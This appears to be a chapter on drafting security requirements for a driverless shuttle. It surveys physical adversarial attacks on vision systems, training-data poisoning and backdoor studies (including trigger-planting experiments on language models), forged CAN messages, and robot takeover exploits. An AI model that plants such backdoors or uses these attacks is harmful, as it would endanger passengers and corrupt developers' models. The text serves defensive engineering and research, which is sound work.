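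Real attacks look much more like the sticker than like faint changes to every pixel. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys dozens of them. Researchers have hidden pedestrians from detectors with printed patterns, including one that works on both ordinary and infrared cameras. Posters that blend into the road surface have made detectors register nonexistent objects, and patches that resemble dirt on the road have steered a lane-keeping system to one side. Reflected sunlight, shadows and projected images can also change how a network classifies a sign.

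In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences assumed an attacker limited to small changes without naming any real system whose attackers have that limit. They give the example of people who illegally stream boxing matches and need to get past automatic copyright checks. These people crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what the attacker may do, and distinguish five possibilities.

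| What the attacker may supply | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | Faint changes to the pixels of a camera image |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Stickers on a stop sign that people can still read |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A road poster that resembles a repair |
| Any input with certain content | A pedestrian in any clothing |
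| Any input at all | A screen on the back of a van |

The roadside attacker can use every attack in the table except the first, which requires access to the image after it leaves the camera. They also have little reason to be discreet, because a passer-by who noticed an odd sign would probably not know how to stop a driverless shuttle.

Gilmer and colleagues also regard it as a warning sign if the attacker has an easier way to succeed without causing a classification error. Anybody can attack the shuttle this way by putting a bag over a stop sign, and no value of ε protects against that.

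The robustness property is valuable because a proof of it covers every change within ε, including those nobody has thought of. Hu and colleagues point out that a defence without a proof may pass today's tests and fail against a better attack. An engineer could reasonably use certified radius to choose between two networks, but offering it as the security clause would be a mistake, because a network could meet that clause and still miss a sign with a sticker on it.

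A clause could instead list physical changes. For example, it might require the shuttle to recognise a stop sign from 5 to 50 m away, by day and by night, with stickers covering up to 10% of the sign's face. A tester can run this test with a printer and a ladder. Proofs are also starting to cover such changes. Researchers have extended smoothing to geometric changes such as rotation, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends it to changes in what an image shows. However, any such list will be incomplete. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that do nothing by day but cause misreadings under a vehicle's headlights, and a list written after daytime trials could easily omit them.

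### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from leading US brands. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

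Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide signs from cars. Of the four cars tested, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign type. The researchers generated each attack on two research models, giving 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. They could not inspect the cars' software, so the attacks depended on patterns that fooled the research models also working on the cars. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

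Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred between models in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while one who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the approach consists of m periods, each long enough for recognition, and the attack works in period j with probability fⱼ, then

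P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five periods, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time. Papers on research models had usually reported the average over all images, which is 50% in both cases.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without a memory for signs resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, while two attacks fooled a car that had such a memory. The cars' networks probably also differed enough from the research models that most of the patterns didn't transfer.

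The tests are less reassuring for the shuttle than 28 failed attacks out of 30 might suggest. An attack that works half the time still has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The low test speed also gave the cars more time to recognise the sign. Suppose that a sign is visible for the last 50 m, that recognition takes one second and that an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second. At 5 mph the approach takes about 22 seconds, and the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9²² ≈ 10%. At the shuttle's full speed the approach takes 6 seconds, and the chance is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

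The roadside attacker also knows everything about the shuttle except its secret keys, and so can design a pattern specifically for the shuttle's network. When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of a research model and accounted for memory, they calculated success rates of 5.2%, 6.6% and 45.1% for the three hiding attacks. For one method of creating false signs, the calculated rate was 87.6%, or 64.2% when the pattern had to transfer to other models. The car tests did not include false signs.

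A clause could require the shuttle to remember each sign until the shuttle has passed it. This would make signs harder to hide, but it would also make a false reading last longer. Because the shuttle's route is fixed, a better option is to list every permanent sign in the stored map. The shuttle can then stop wherever the map shows a stop sign, whatever the camera reports, even if a bag covers the sign.

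### From camera to control

Some newer driving systems don't recognise objects as a separate step. They use an end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands, so a property requiring an object's label to stay the same may not apply to them. *AD²* (2026) defines an attack on such a system by its effect on driving. The attacker applies a change Ψ to each image xₜ in a sequence, and the attack succeeds if the resulting control signals disrupt safe driving. An engineer who uses this definition still has to specify what counts as safe driving.

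*Off the Rails* (2026) uses recorded drives to test attacks on end-to-end planners, including GTRS-Dense. A single patch designed to work across many scenes had little effect on GTRS-Dense. Its driving score fell by at most 3.3%, and its collision rate was at most 3.7%. Changing the image data directly harmed the same planner's performance substantially. The paper attributes the patch's small effect to the difficulty of finding one pattern that works in all scenes, not to general robustness. An attacker on the shuttle's route, however, needs a pattern that works at only one junction.

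*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to steer a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses, rather than into a collision. The attacker's car drives ahead of the victim, displays patterns that steer it, and changes them as it monitors where the victim goes. Both vehicles keep to the traffic rules. In a simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tried it on a small physical car, which is far from a test on a full-size vehicle in traffic. Even so, the result exposes a gap in the shuttle's requirements, because a shuttle could turn off its route and drive down the wrong street without ever leaving its lane.

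Conversely, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the vehicle after tracking, planning and control had processed the detector's output. The shuttle's perception clause should therefore cover what the whole vehicle does. A clause about the detector alone could reject a safe shuttle or accept one that an attacker can lead away.

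### Poisoned training data

An attacker may tamper with the training data long before the shuttle reaches the road. For example, the manufacturer might buy labelled images from a contractor, and one of the contractor's employees might alter some of them. Attackers commonly aim to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong outputs only when a particular trigger is present, such as a small yellow square on a sign. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

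A requirement that limits poisoned training data has to specify a unit. Limits have often been set as a fraction of the data, on the assumption that clean data dilutes the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase but wrote normally otherwise.

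The attack did not succeed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task.

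Suppose that a clause allowed 0.001% of the training text to be poisoned. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words). The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the limit would allow

0.00001 × 12 billion ÷ 1,680 ≈ 71 documents

which is fewer than the number that failed. For the largest model, with 260 billion tokens, the same limit would allow about 1,550 documents, six times as many as the attack needed. A fraction therefore becomes a weaker limit as the data grows. A count fits the attacker better too, since a dishonest employee can alter a certain number of examples in a week, however many others the manufacturer has.

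However, keeping the number of poisoned examples below 250 does not guarantee safety. Souly and colleagues tested a few kinds of backdoor in language models, and another attack or an image network might need fewer examples. The number also does not account for the clean data around the poisoned examples, which matters more than engineers had assumed.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for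 the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

One suggested explanation is that the name Michael always occurs with the task of continuing numbers in the poisoned lists, so either could predict German. Training on these lists mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name distinguishes the German examples, and it becomes the trigger.

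The effect also occurred in a small image classifier, which is closer to the shuttle's cameras. The poison was 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When Clarke and colleagues put the patch on other digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. Nobody has shown this in a full driving system, but the mechanism doesn't depend on language.

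These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed their poison with plenty of clean data. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary, however much clean data there is. Together, the two studies count against setting a limit on poisoned data as a fraction of the training data. Clarke and colleagues' results also count against the common check of training a trial model on each contractor's batch separately, which may find nothing wrong with any batch. The manufacturer has to test the model trained on all the data. Since the testers don't know an attacker's trigger, they should also plant triggers of their own and see whether the vehicle stays safe.

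### The shuttle's perception clause

The clause needs a second attacker, the data attacker, who can add or alter up to 1,000 training examples for any one model. This figure and those that follow are illustrative. The roadside attacker's equipment also includes printed patterns, clothing, solid objects and screens. For this clause, the engineers assume that the lidar's distance measurements are genuine.

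The property concerns people and objects in the shuttle's lane. If the shuttle starts to brake within 0.8 seconds, it travels 6.6 m before braking and 11.6 m while braking, a total of 18.2 m. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 5.4 m before it stops. The shuttle can therefore stop for anybody 25 m ahead.

Even with a badly poisoned camera model, the shuttle could stop for an obstacle if any solid object that the lidar measures in the lane triggers the brakes. The software should not wait for a learned model to classify the object first, because Gupta and Passerone cite attacks in which specially shaped objects mislead camera and lidar recognition together. If only the cameras mistake a poster for an obstacle, the shuttle can pass it at walking pace, so an attacker can delay the shuttle but not strand it in a junction.

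Temporary signs are not on the map. The operator has to enter them before the service starts or accept them as a residual risk. Traffic lights need a clause of their own, since a map can't show their colour. The perception clause reads:

> When the roadside attacker places, wears or displays any pattern or object along the route, or the data attacker has altered the training data, the shuttle shall keep to its route and stop at every stop sign on its map. It shall also start braking within 0.8 seconds for any person walking or standing, or any stationary object, in its lane 25 m ahead, and shall stop before reaching them. If only the cameras report an obstacle, the shuttle shall slow to 5 km/h and shall not stop inside a junction. These requirements apply in all conditions in which the shuttle carries passengers. To show that the shuttle meets them, the manufacturer shall complete 300 track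 trials without a failure for each kind of pattern, object and display, using designs by testers who know the shuttle's models. It shall repeat the trials with models in which the testers have planted triggers, and shall record who supplied and labelled each training example.

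## Messages, networks and remote commands

The shuttle also acts on messages. Its on-board computers send each other steering and braking commands, traffic lights transmit their colour by radio, and the control centre tells the shuttle when to leave a stop. A camera can't confirm that an order came from the control centre, so the message itself has to include proof of its origin. A communication clause can require six properties, each of which counters a different attack.

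| Property | Attack it answers | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: the message comes from the sender it names | Somebody sends an order in the control centre's name | A secret key that only genuine senders hold |
| Integrity: nobody has changed the content | Somebody changes "wait" to "leave" | A tag computed from the content and the key |
| Freshness: the message is new and recent | Somebody repeats an old order or holds one back | A counter, a timestamp or a random number from the receiver |
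| Confidentiality: only the intended readers can read it | Somebody listens to passengers' requests | Encryption |
| Availability: messages arrive in time | Somebody jams or floods the link | A second link, and a fallback state for when both fail |
| Authority: the sender may give this order | A genuine traffic light orders the doors to open | A list of who may order what |

A confidentiality requirement has to specify who may read the data. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a report that the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, regularly sent sensor data and sound recordings to remote servers. The connections were encrypted, which kept eavesdroppers from reading the data but did not stop it from reaching a recipient the owner might object to.

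### Forged and repeated messages inside the vehicle

In 2015 Miller and Valasek attacked their Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They entered through the entertainment system, sent commands on the car's internal network and stopped it from accelerating while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled the affected models.

The internal network was a Controller Area Network (CAN), which most vehicles still use. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha explain in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) that CAN treats every connected device as trustworthy. A message carries an identifier for its type, such as a torque command, but no proof of who sent it or when. Any device can compute a valid error check for a message because the check uses no key. Classic CAN also limits each message to 8 bytes of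 data, which leaves little room for security.

A message authentication code (MAC) with a counter supplies what is missing. The sender computes a tag

t = MAC(k, i ‖ m ‖ c)

where k is a secret key that the sender and receiver share, i is the identifier, m is the content, c is a counter that rises with every message, and ‖ means joining the parts together. The receiver computes the tag again and compares. It also remembers L, the counter of the last message it accepted, and accepts a new message only if the tag matches and c > L.

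Suppose L is 1,000 and an attacker has recorded a command to accelerate with counter 400. Sending it again fails because 400 is less than 1,000. Changing the counter to 1,001 also fails, because the old tag no longer matches and the attacker can't compute a new one without k.

Krishnamoorthy and Nandha tested this on a newer form of CAN whose messages hold 64 bytes of data. One device sent torque commands every 10 milliseconds, following a script of motorway and city driving. A separate adapter without the key recorded ten commands for 75% torque on the motorway and repeated them during scripted braking. The unprotected receiver acted on all ten, while the protected one rejected them and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. This was a bench test with both ends on one chip, and it didn't include delayed messages.

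The counter also has to survive a loss of power, or an attacker could switch the receiver off and on and replay old messages. In their design, each end saves a value that the counter has not yet reached and restarts from there. After a restart, the receiver may therefore reject up to 1,536 genuine messages. At one message every 10 milliseconds, that takes about 15 seconds, during which the shuttle could travel 128 m. Saving the value more often reduces the loss to 24 messages but wears out the memory sooner. A clause that required only that the receiver reject replays would permit the 15-second gap.

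Carmakers mostly protect CAN with SecOC, a protocol from the vehicle software standards association AUTOSAR. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), the sender computes the authentication tag from the message's identifier, content and full counter or timestamp. To save space, it can transmit only part of the tag. Two of the standard's three profiles shorten the tag to 24 bits and the third to 28, although according to the specification, 64 bits or more are generally considered sufficient against guessing.

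An attacker who can put 1,000 guesses a second on the network would need, on average,

2²⁴ ÷ 1,000 ≈ 16,800 s

or about 4.7 hours, to get one message past a 24-bit tag. With 64 bits it would take over 500 million years. A receiver may also retry a failed message against later counter values, which gives each guess more chances.

"The internal network shall use SecOC" would be a poor requirement, because a vehicle could comply with the standard and still be open to attack. One of the 24-bit profiles has no counter or timestamp, so it doesn't stop replays, and another setting lets messages through after they have failed authentication.

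A further weakness of a shared key, as Krishnamoorthy and Nandha point out, is that any device that can check a tag can also make one. If the shuttle's door controller holds the key for braking commands to read them, whoever takes over the controller can forge those commands. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) proposes adding a check that proves which device sent a message. It also considers a simpler remedy, in which a device that notices forgeries in its name broadcasts a warning, but an attacker could use such warnings to disrupt the network.

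Authentication doesn't stop a compromised device from flooding the network. When two CAN devices transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so a device that keeps sending low-identifier messages can crowd out the others. Engineers can put the steering and brakes on a separate network, behind a gateway that forwards only listed messages at a limited rate.

### How old a message may be

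At 30 km/h, a shuttle whose position is in a message 200 milliseconds old has since moved

8.3 m/s × 0.2 s ≈ 1.7 m

which is more than three times the margin on either side of its lane. If the message describes a car approaching at 50 km/h, the gap between them has shrunk by 4.4 m. The same delay hardly matters for an order to wait at a stop. The clause should therefore set an age limit for each use.

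A counter can't enforce a limit on a message's age. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha note that their receiver checks the order of messages and not their age, so an attacker can hold back a message and deliver it later if the receiver hasn't accepted a newer one. A timestamp reveals the delay if both clocks are right. If the clocks may differ by up to 50 milliseconds, a receiver that must reject every message older than 200 milliseconds has to reject any that appears older than 150 milliseconds. An attacker who can change a clock, as in the attacks on Galileo receivers, can defeat the check.

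The shuttle can avoid relying on anybody else's clock by sending the control centre a new random number every 100 milliseconds. The centre includes the latest number in its next order, and the tag covers it. Nobody could have composed the order before the shuttle issued that number, so the shuttle can use its own clock to calculate the order's maximum possible age. This requires a working two-way link, which roadside broadcasts don't have.

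### Certificates and false messages from genuine senders

The shuttle meets vehicles and traffic lights with which it shares no secret key. IEEE 1609.2, the main American standard for securing such messages, uses digital signatures instead. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A trusted authority vouches for the public key by issuing a certificate, which also lists the kinds of message its holder may send. A car's certificate, for example, needn't include permission to announce that a light is green.

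A valid signature proves which key signed the message, but the message may still be false. Mollah and colleagues describe how an attacker who has taken over a roadside unit can send false traffic alerts and false sensor data to every vehicle in range, or suppress genuine warnings. Such an attacker is an insider because the unit's certificate is real.

Shared perception, in which vehicles exchange what their sensors detect, makes this more serious. A false report could show a pedestrian who isn't there, or an empty lane where somebody is standing. The shuttle can check a report against its own lidar when both cover the same area, but shared perception is most useful for areas the lidar can't see, such as behind a parked van.

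Where the shuttle's own sensors can't reach, it could compare reports from several senders. As with sensors, it needs three independent senders to outvote one false report, and there may not be three on an empty street. Vehicles also commonly switch between several certificates to avoid being tracked, so three certificates may belong to one car.

Misbehaviour detection looks for implausible messages, such as a report that a car jumped 50 m in a tenth of a second or drove through a building. An attacker who knows the checks can send a false report that passes them. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when few senders are dishonest. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 senders are lying and that a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9 liars and about 100 honest senders. An authority that cancelled every flagged certificate would shut out about 11 honest senders for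 each liar. A more reasonable policy is to ignore a suspicious message at once but cancel the sender's certificate only after repeated evidence.

The shuttle's engineers can also limit what outside messages can do. A report may add an obstacle but never remove one that the shuttle's own sensors have found. The shuttle enters a junction only if its camera and the traffic light's message both show green. If an unconfirmed report mentions a pedestrian, the shuttle slows to walking pace, as it does when only the cameras report an obstacle. A dishonest sender can then delay the shuttle but can't cause a collision. The drawback is that shared data does little to make the shuttle faster, although speed is one of the main reasons for sharing it.

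### Drones and robots

Security is often optional on drone and robot links. The second version of MAVLink, a protocol that many small drones use, lets an operator sign messages with a shared key and a timestamp, but doesn't encrypt them. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, can give each program a certificate and a list of the data it may send and receive. Developers have to turn this on, and unless they choose the strict setting, a program without the necessary security files still starts, unprotected. A security requirement should therefore state what the drone or robot does with an unsigned command.

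Encryption did not secure robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, because attackers could obtain the keys. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on four models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the robots encrypted messages on this connection with keys built into the software, and Makris had published those keys in July. Anyone nearby who had the keys could pass as an authorised user and take complete control of a robot, which could then attack others in range without human help. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found similar faults in the Unitree Go2, including a predictable token for opening a connection and a default password.

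The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports a second attack, in 2026, in which the researcher Olivier Laflamme took over a Unitree G1 by Bluetooth in several steps. One step exploited a failure of authority, because Unitree's cloud service decrypted a robot's secret key for any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. The login was genuine, so a clause that demanded only authenticity would not have prevented this. Laflamme also showed that one robot could attack another, though he tried it on only two robots in one room.

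Unitree responded better this time, adding the ownership check by early August and paying Laflamme $5,000. The faults inside the robot take longer to fix, and SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported no publicly confirmed repair for the G1's education model as of 27 August 2026. The lesson for the shuttle is to require a different key in every vehicle, so that an attacker who extracts one key gains control of only that shuttle.

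### Remote operation and loss of link

If an operator in the control centre can drive the shuttle around a fallen branch by watching its cameras, the video needs the same protection as the commands. An attacker who replayed earlier video of an empty road could cause an honest operator to drive into somebody.

Network delays in both directions add to the operator's reaction time. If the picture takes 150 milliseconds to arrive, the operator needs 800 to react and the command takes 50 to reach the shuttle, the shuttle responds one second after the event. It travels 8.3 m in that time at full speed but only 1.4 m at 5 km/h, so the engineers limit remote driving to that lower speed. Each picture can carry a new random number, which the control centre's computer returns with the next command. The shuttle can then calculate how old the picture on the operator's screen was, and reject the command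 if the picture was more than 0.3 seconds old.

Cryptography can't prevent an attacker from jamming or deleting a stop order. The engineers can instead make the shuttle depend on a repeated permission to continue, which expires after 5 seconds. If an attacker blocks these messages, the permission expires and the shuttle stops.

The fallback state depends on whether the shuttle is under remote control or driving itself. Under remote control, it has to stop at once. At 5 km/h it travels 0.4 m in the 0.3 seconds it takes to detect the loss of signal and another 0.6 m while braking gently, about 1 m in all. When it is driving itself, an immediate stop would let anyone with a jammer halt it anywhere on the route, so it should continue to the next stop and wait there. Stops are no more than 400 m apart, so this takes at most 48 seconds at full speed, and the clause allows 90 seconds to account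 for traffic. During that time the control centre can't stop the shuttle, even if an underpass ahead is flooded, and the operator has to accept this as a residual risk.

Other systems need a different fallback state. Many drones fly home when they lose their link, but they usually need satellite signals to do this, and the same attacker may be jamming those. A clause for a drone should also state where it lands if it has neither the link nor satellite signals.

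### Replaceable cryptography

All these protections assume that nobody can break the cryptography, and a vehicle may have to rely on it for well over a decade. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

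The statement doesn't name the weakened algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The signatures in IEEE 1609.2 use elliptic curves, unlike the MACs inside the vehicle.

Any post-quantum standards written into the clause may later need to be replaced. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic studied the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and found no practical way to break them, but has become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum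 computers. No deployed system was affected, but a shuttle that could use only HAWK would have needed a new signature scheme.

The clause should therefore require that the manufacturer can replace any algorithm. Otto reports that the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December treats replaceability as at least as important as strength. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the advisory's warning that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection may later need costly new hardware.

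Engineers have to design the shuttle from the start so that its signature algorithm can be replaced. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, so the shuttle's radios, memory and message formats need spare capacity. After the change, the shuttle must also refuse the old algorithm, or an attacker will keep using it. The command to change algorithms can't rely only on a signature that somebody may have broken. The engineers can require two signatures based on different mathematics, or make the change by cable in the depot.

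Replacing an encryption algorithm is more urgent than replacing a signature algorithm. An attacker can record encrypted passenger data today and read it years later, and a new algorithm will not protect data that has already been recorded. To forge a command, an attacker has to break the signature while the shuttle still accepts it, so replacing the signature algorithm before it can be broken prevents the attack.

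### The shuttle's communication clause

The clause needs a third attacker, the network attacker, who can read, delete, delay, repeat and send messages on every radio link. This attacker also holds the keys of any one roadside unit or other vehicle, and controls any one on-board computer that has no authority to steer or brake, such as the one that runs the language model. The bound on this attacker excludes the control centre's keys, so their theft is a residual risk unless the engineers write another clause. The approved algorithms go in a separate design constraint. As before, the figures are illustrative.

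> In all conditions in which the shuttle carries passengers, and whichever messages the network attacker interferes with, the shuttle shall not carry out an order that is forged, altered, repeated, more than 5 seconds old or beyond its sender's authority. The attacker shall not be able to delay the shuttle's own steering and braking commands by more than 20 milliseconds. No message from a roadside unit or another vehicle shall cause the shuttle to pass a red light, ignore an obstacle that its sensors have detected or stop inside a junction. An operator shall not drive the shuttle remotely at more than 5 km/h, and the shuttle shall stop within 1.5 m if it receives no valid command for 0.3 seconds. If the control centre's permission to continue expires while the shuttle is driving itself, it shall stop within 90 seconds, at the next stop on its route or elsewhere outside any junction. Keys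 taken from one shuttle shall not work on another. The manufacturer shall be able to replace every cryptographic algorithm and key in the fleet within 30 days without changing hardware. To show that the shuttle meets these requirements, the manufacturer shall complete 300 failure-free track trials for each kind of interference, with testers who know the design and hold the keys that the attacker may hold. It shall also replace all the algorithms once before the service opens.

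## Onboard software, updates and suppliers

The communication clause requires the shuttle to drive safely even when an attacker controls one on-board computer that has no authority to steer or brake. The attacker might gain that control through a flaw in a program, a false update, or a part that already contained hostile code when the manufacturer bought it.

*The HACMS program* describes how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found in 2010 that all the internal networks of an ordinary car were connected. Any control unit could send messages to any other, so an intruder could replace the software on all of them. In 2011 they did the same without touching the car, by four routes. One was a song on a CD, which played normally on a PC but exploited a flaw in the car's player. If a clause only required keeping hostile code out, its drafters would have to anticipate every such route.

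### Secure start-up

Secure start-up ensures that a computer begins with approved software. A small program in read-only memory uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. If an attacker has altered one of these later programs, its signature no longer matches and the computer does not run that program.

The check doesn't protect against flaws in approved software, which an attacker can exploit after the computer has started. Restarting the shuttle every night removes hostile code that exists only in working memory, but the attacker can exploit the same flaw again in the morning. The requirement also has to specify what happens when a check fails. The shuttle can run with a blank passenger display, but it has to stay in the depot if the braking software fails the check.

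### From the display to the brakes

Under the principle of least privilege, each program can do only what its task requires. For example, engineers could write that "the passenger display may request the next stop and shall have no other effect on braking". Prohibiting any effect on braking would be too strict, because passengers use the display to ask for the next stop. The engineers' requirement is an informal case of noninterference, a formal property.

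The engineers then assume that the display and the braking program share a computer, and look for every path between them.

| Path from the display to the brakes | Requirement that closes it |
|---|---|
| The display sends a braking command over the network | The gateway forwards only stop requests from the display, at most one a second |
| It overwrites the braking program's memory | The operating system gives each program its own memory |
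| It uses up the processor's time | The operating system reserves time for the braking program |
| It tells a device, such as a graphics chip, to write directly to memory | The hardware confines each device to its own part of memory |
| It asks a more powerful program to brake | That program checks what the display may ask for |
| It alters the stored copy of the braking program | Only the update program can write to that storage |

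The third row needs a number, which would be 12 milliseconds if the operating system ran in a fixed 10-millisecond cycle and reserved the first 2 milliseconds for the braking program. In the worst case, a command arrives just after the program has read its input, waits almost 10 milliseconds for the next cycle and takes 2 more to process. Hostile code in the display can't lengthen this delay, even if it uses all of the other 8 milliseconds in each cycle.

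Separation doesn't protect against false data on a permitted channel. The lidar has to report obstacles to the braking program, so hostile code inside the lidar could hide a pedestrian without breaking any rule in the table. The engineers have to trust the lidar's software, or buy a second lidar from a different supplier.

### The HACMS programme

The best-documented test of separation in vehicles is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software has certain properties. The vehicles included two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

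In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and that nobody can prevent jamming. They therefore required the aircraft to execute only well-formed commands from the ground station and to follow a set procedure when the link fails. The requirements did not cover an attacker who had stolen an operator's identity.

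A red team of professional attackers working for the programme first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. The team took over the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. Cofer and colleagues report that the team compromised the helicopter's software in less than an hour.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message reaching it would eventually take effect. The red team had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but it could attack only by radio, and it failed to break in.

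The second phase is more relevant to the shuttle. The researchers added a computer running seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, and divided it into two partitions, one for the critical software and the other for Linux and an unverified camera program. The red team had full administrator rights in the Linux partition, so it could run any code there, and during one flight it destroyed the camera program. In six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The researchers changed the helicopter in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

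The third phase added attacks through insiders and suppliers. In one flight test of the helicopter, a maintenance device introduced a virus through a USB socket. In another, hostile code in the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The final software stopped both attacks, although the flight control computer still ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the computer running seL4 stood between it and the outside world.

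They also report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts they had re-engineered. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report from the leader of the red team, praises an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained. The two accounts are compatible, because the remaining weaknesses were mostly in areas the proofs did not cover. The programme had excluded many aspects of communications security. Some users of the tools believed that the guarantees were stronger than they were.

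Other weaknesses were in the specifications. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and an attacker could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the specification overestimated how well it could brake. The shuttle's engineers could easily make the same mistake about braking. If a wet road allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared instead of 3, the shuttle needs 17.4 m to stop instead of 11.6 m. Even with a perfectly verified braking program, it would hit anything between those two distances.

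DARPA later let anyone at the 2021 DEF CON hacking convention try to take over the quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reported that nobody succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the red team's result, since convention visitors had far less time than the red team's six weeks.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

A kernel is the part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor. The seL4 kernel is unusually small, at about 10,000 lines of code. A program running on it can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a permission that the kernel issues and checks. Proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification and that it protects the integrity and confidentiality of each program's data.

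The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its description states and that no device writes directly to memory it shouldn't reach. The second assumption is why the table above has a row for graphics chips. The confidentiality proof does not cover attacks that infer secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor takes.

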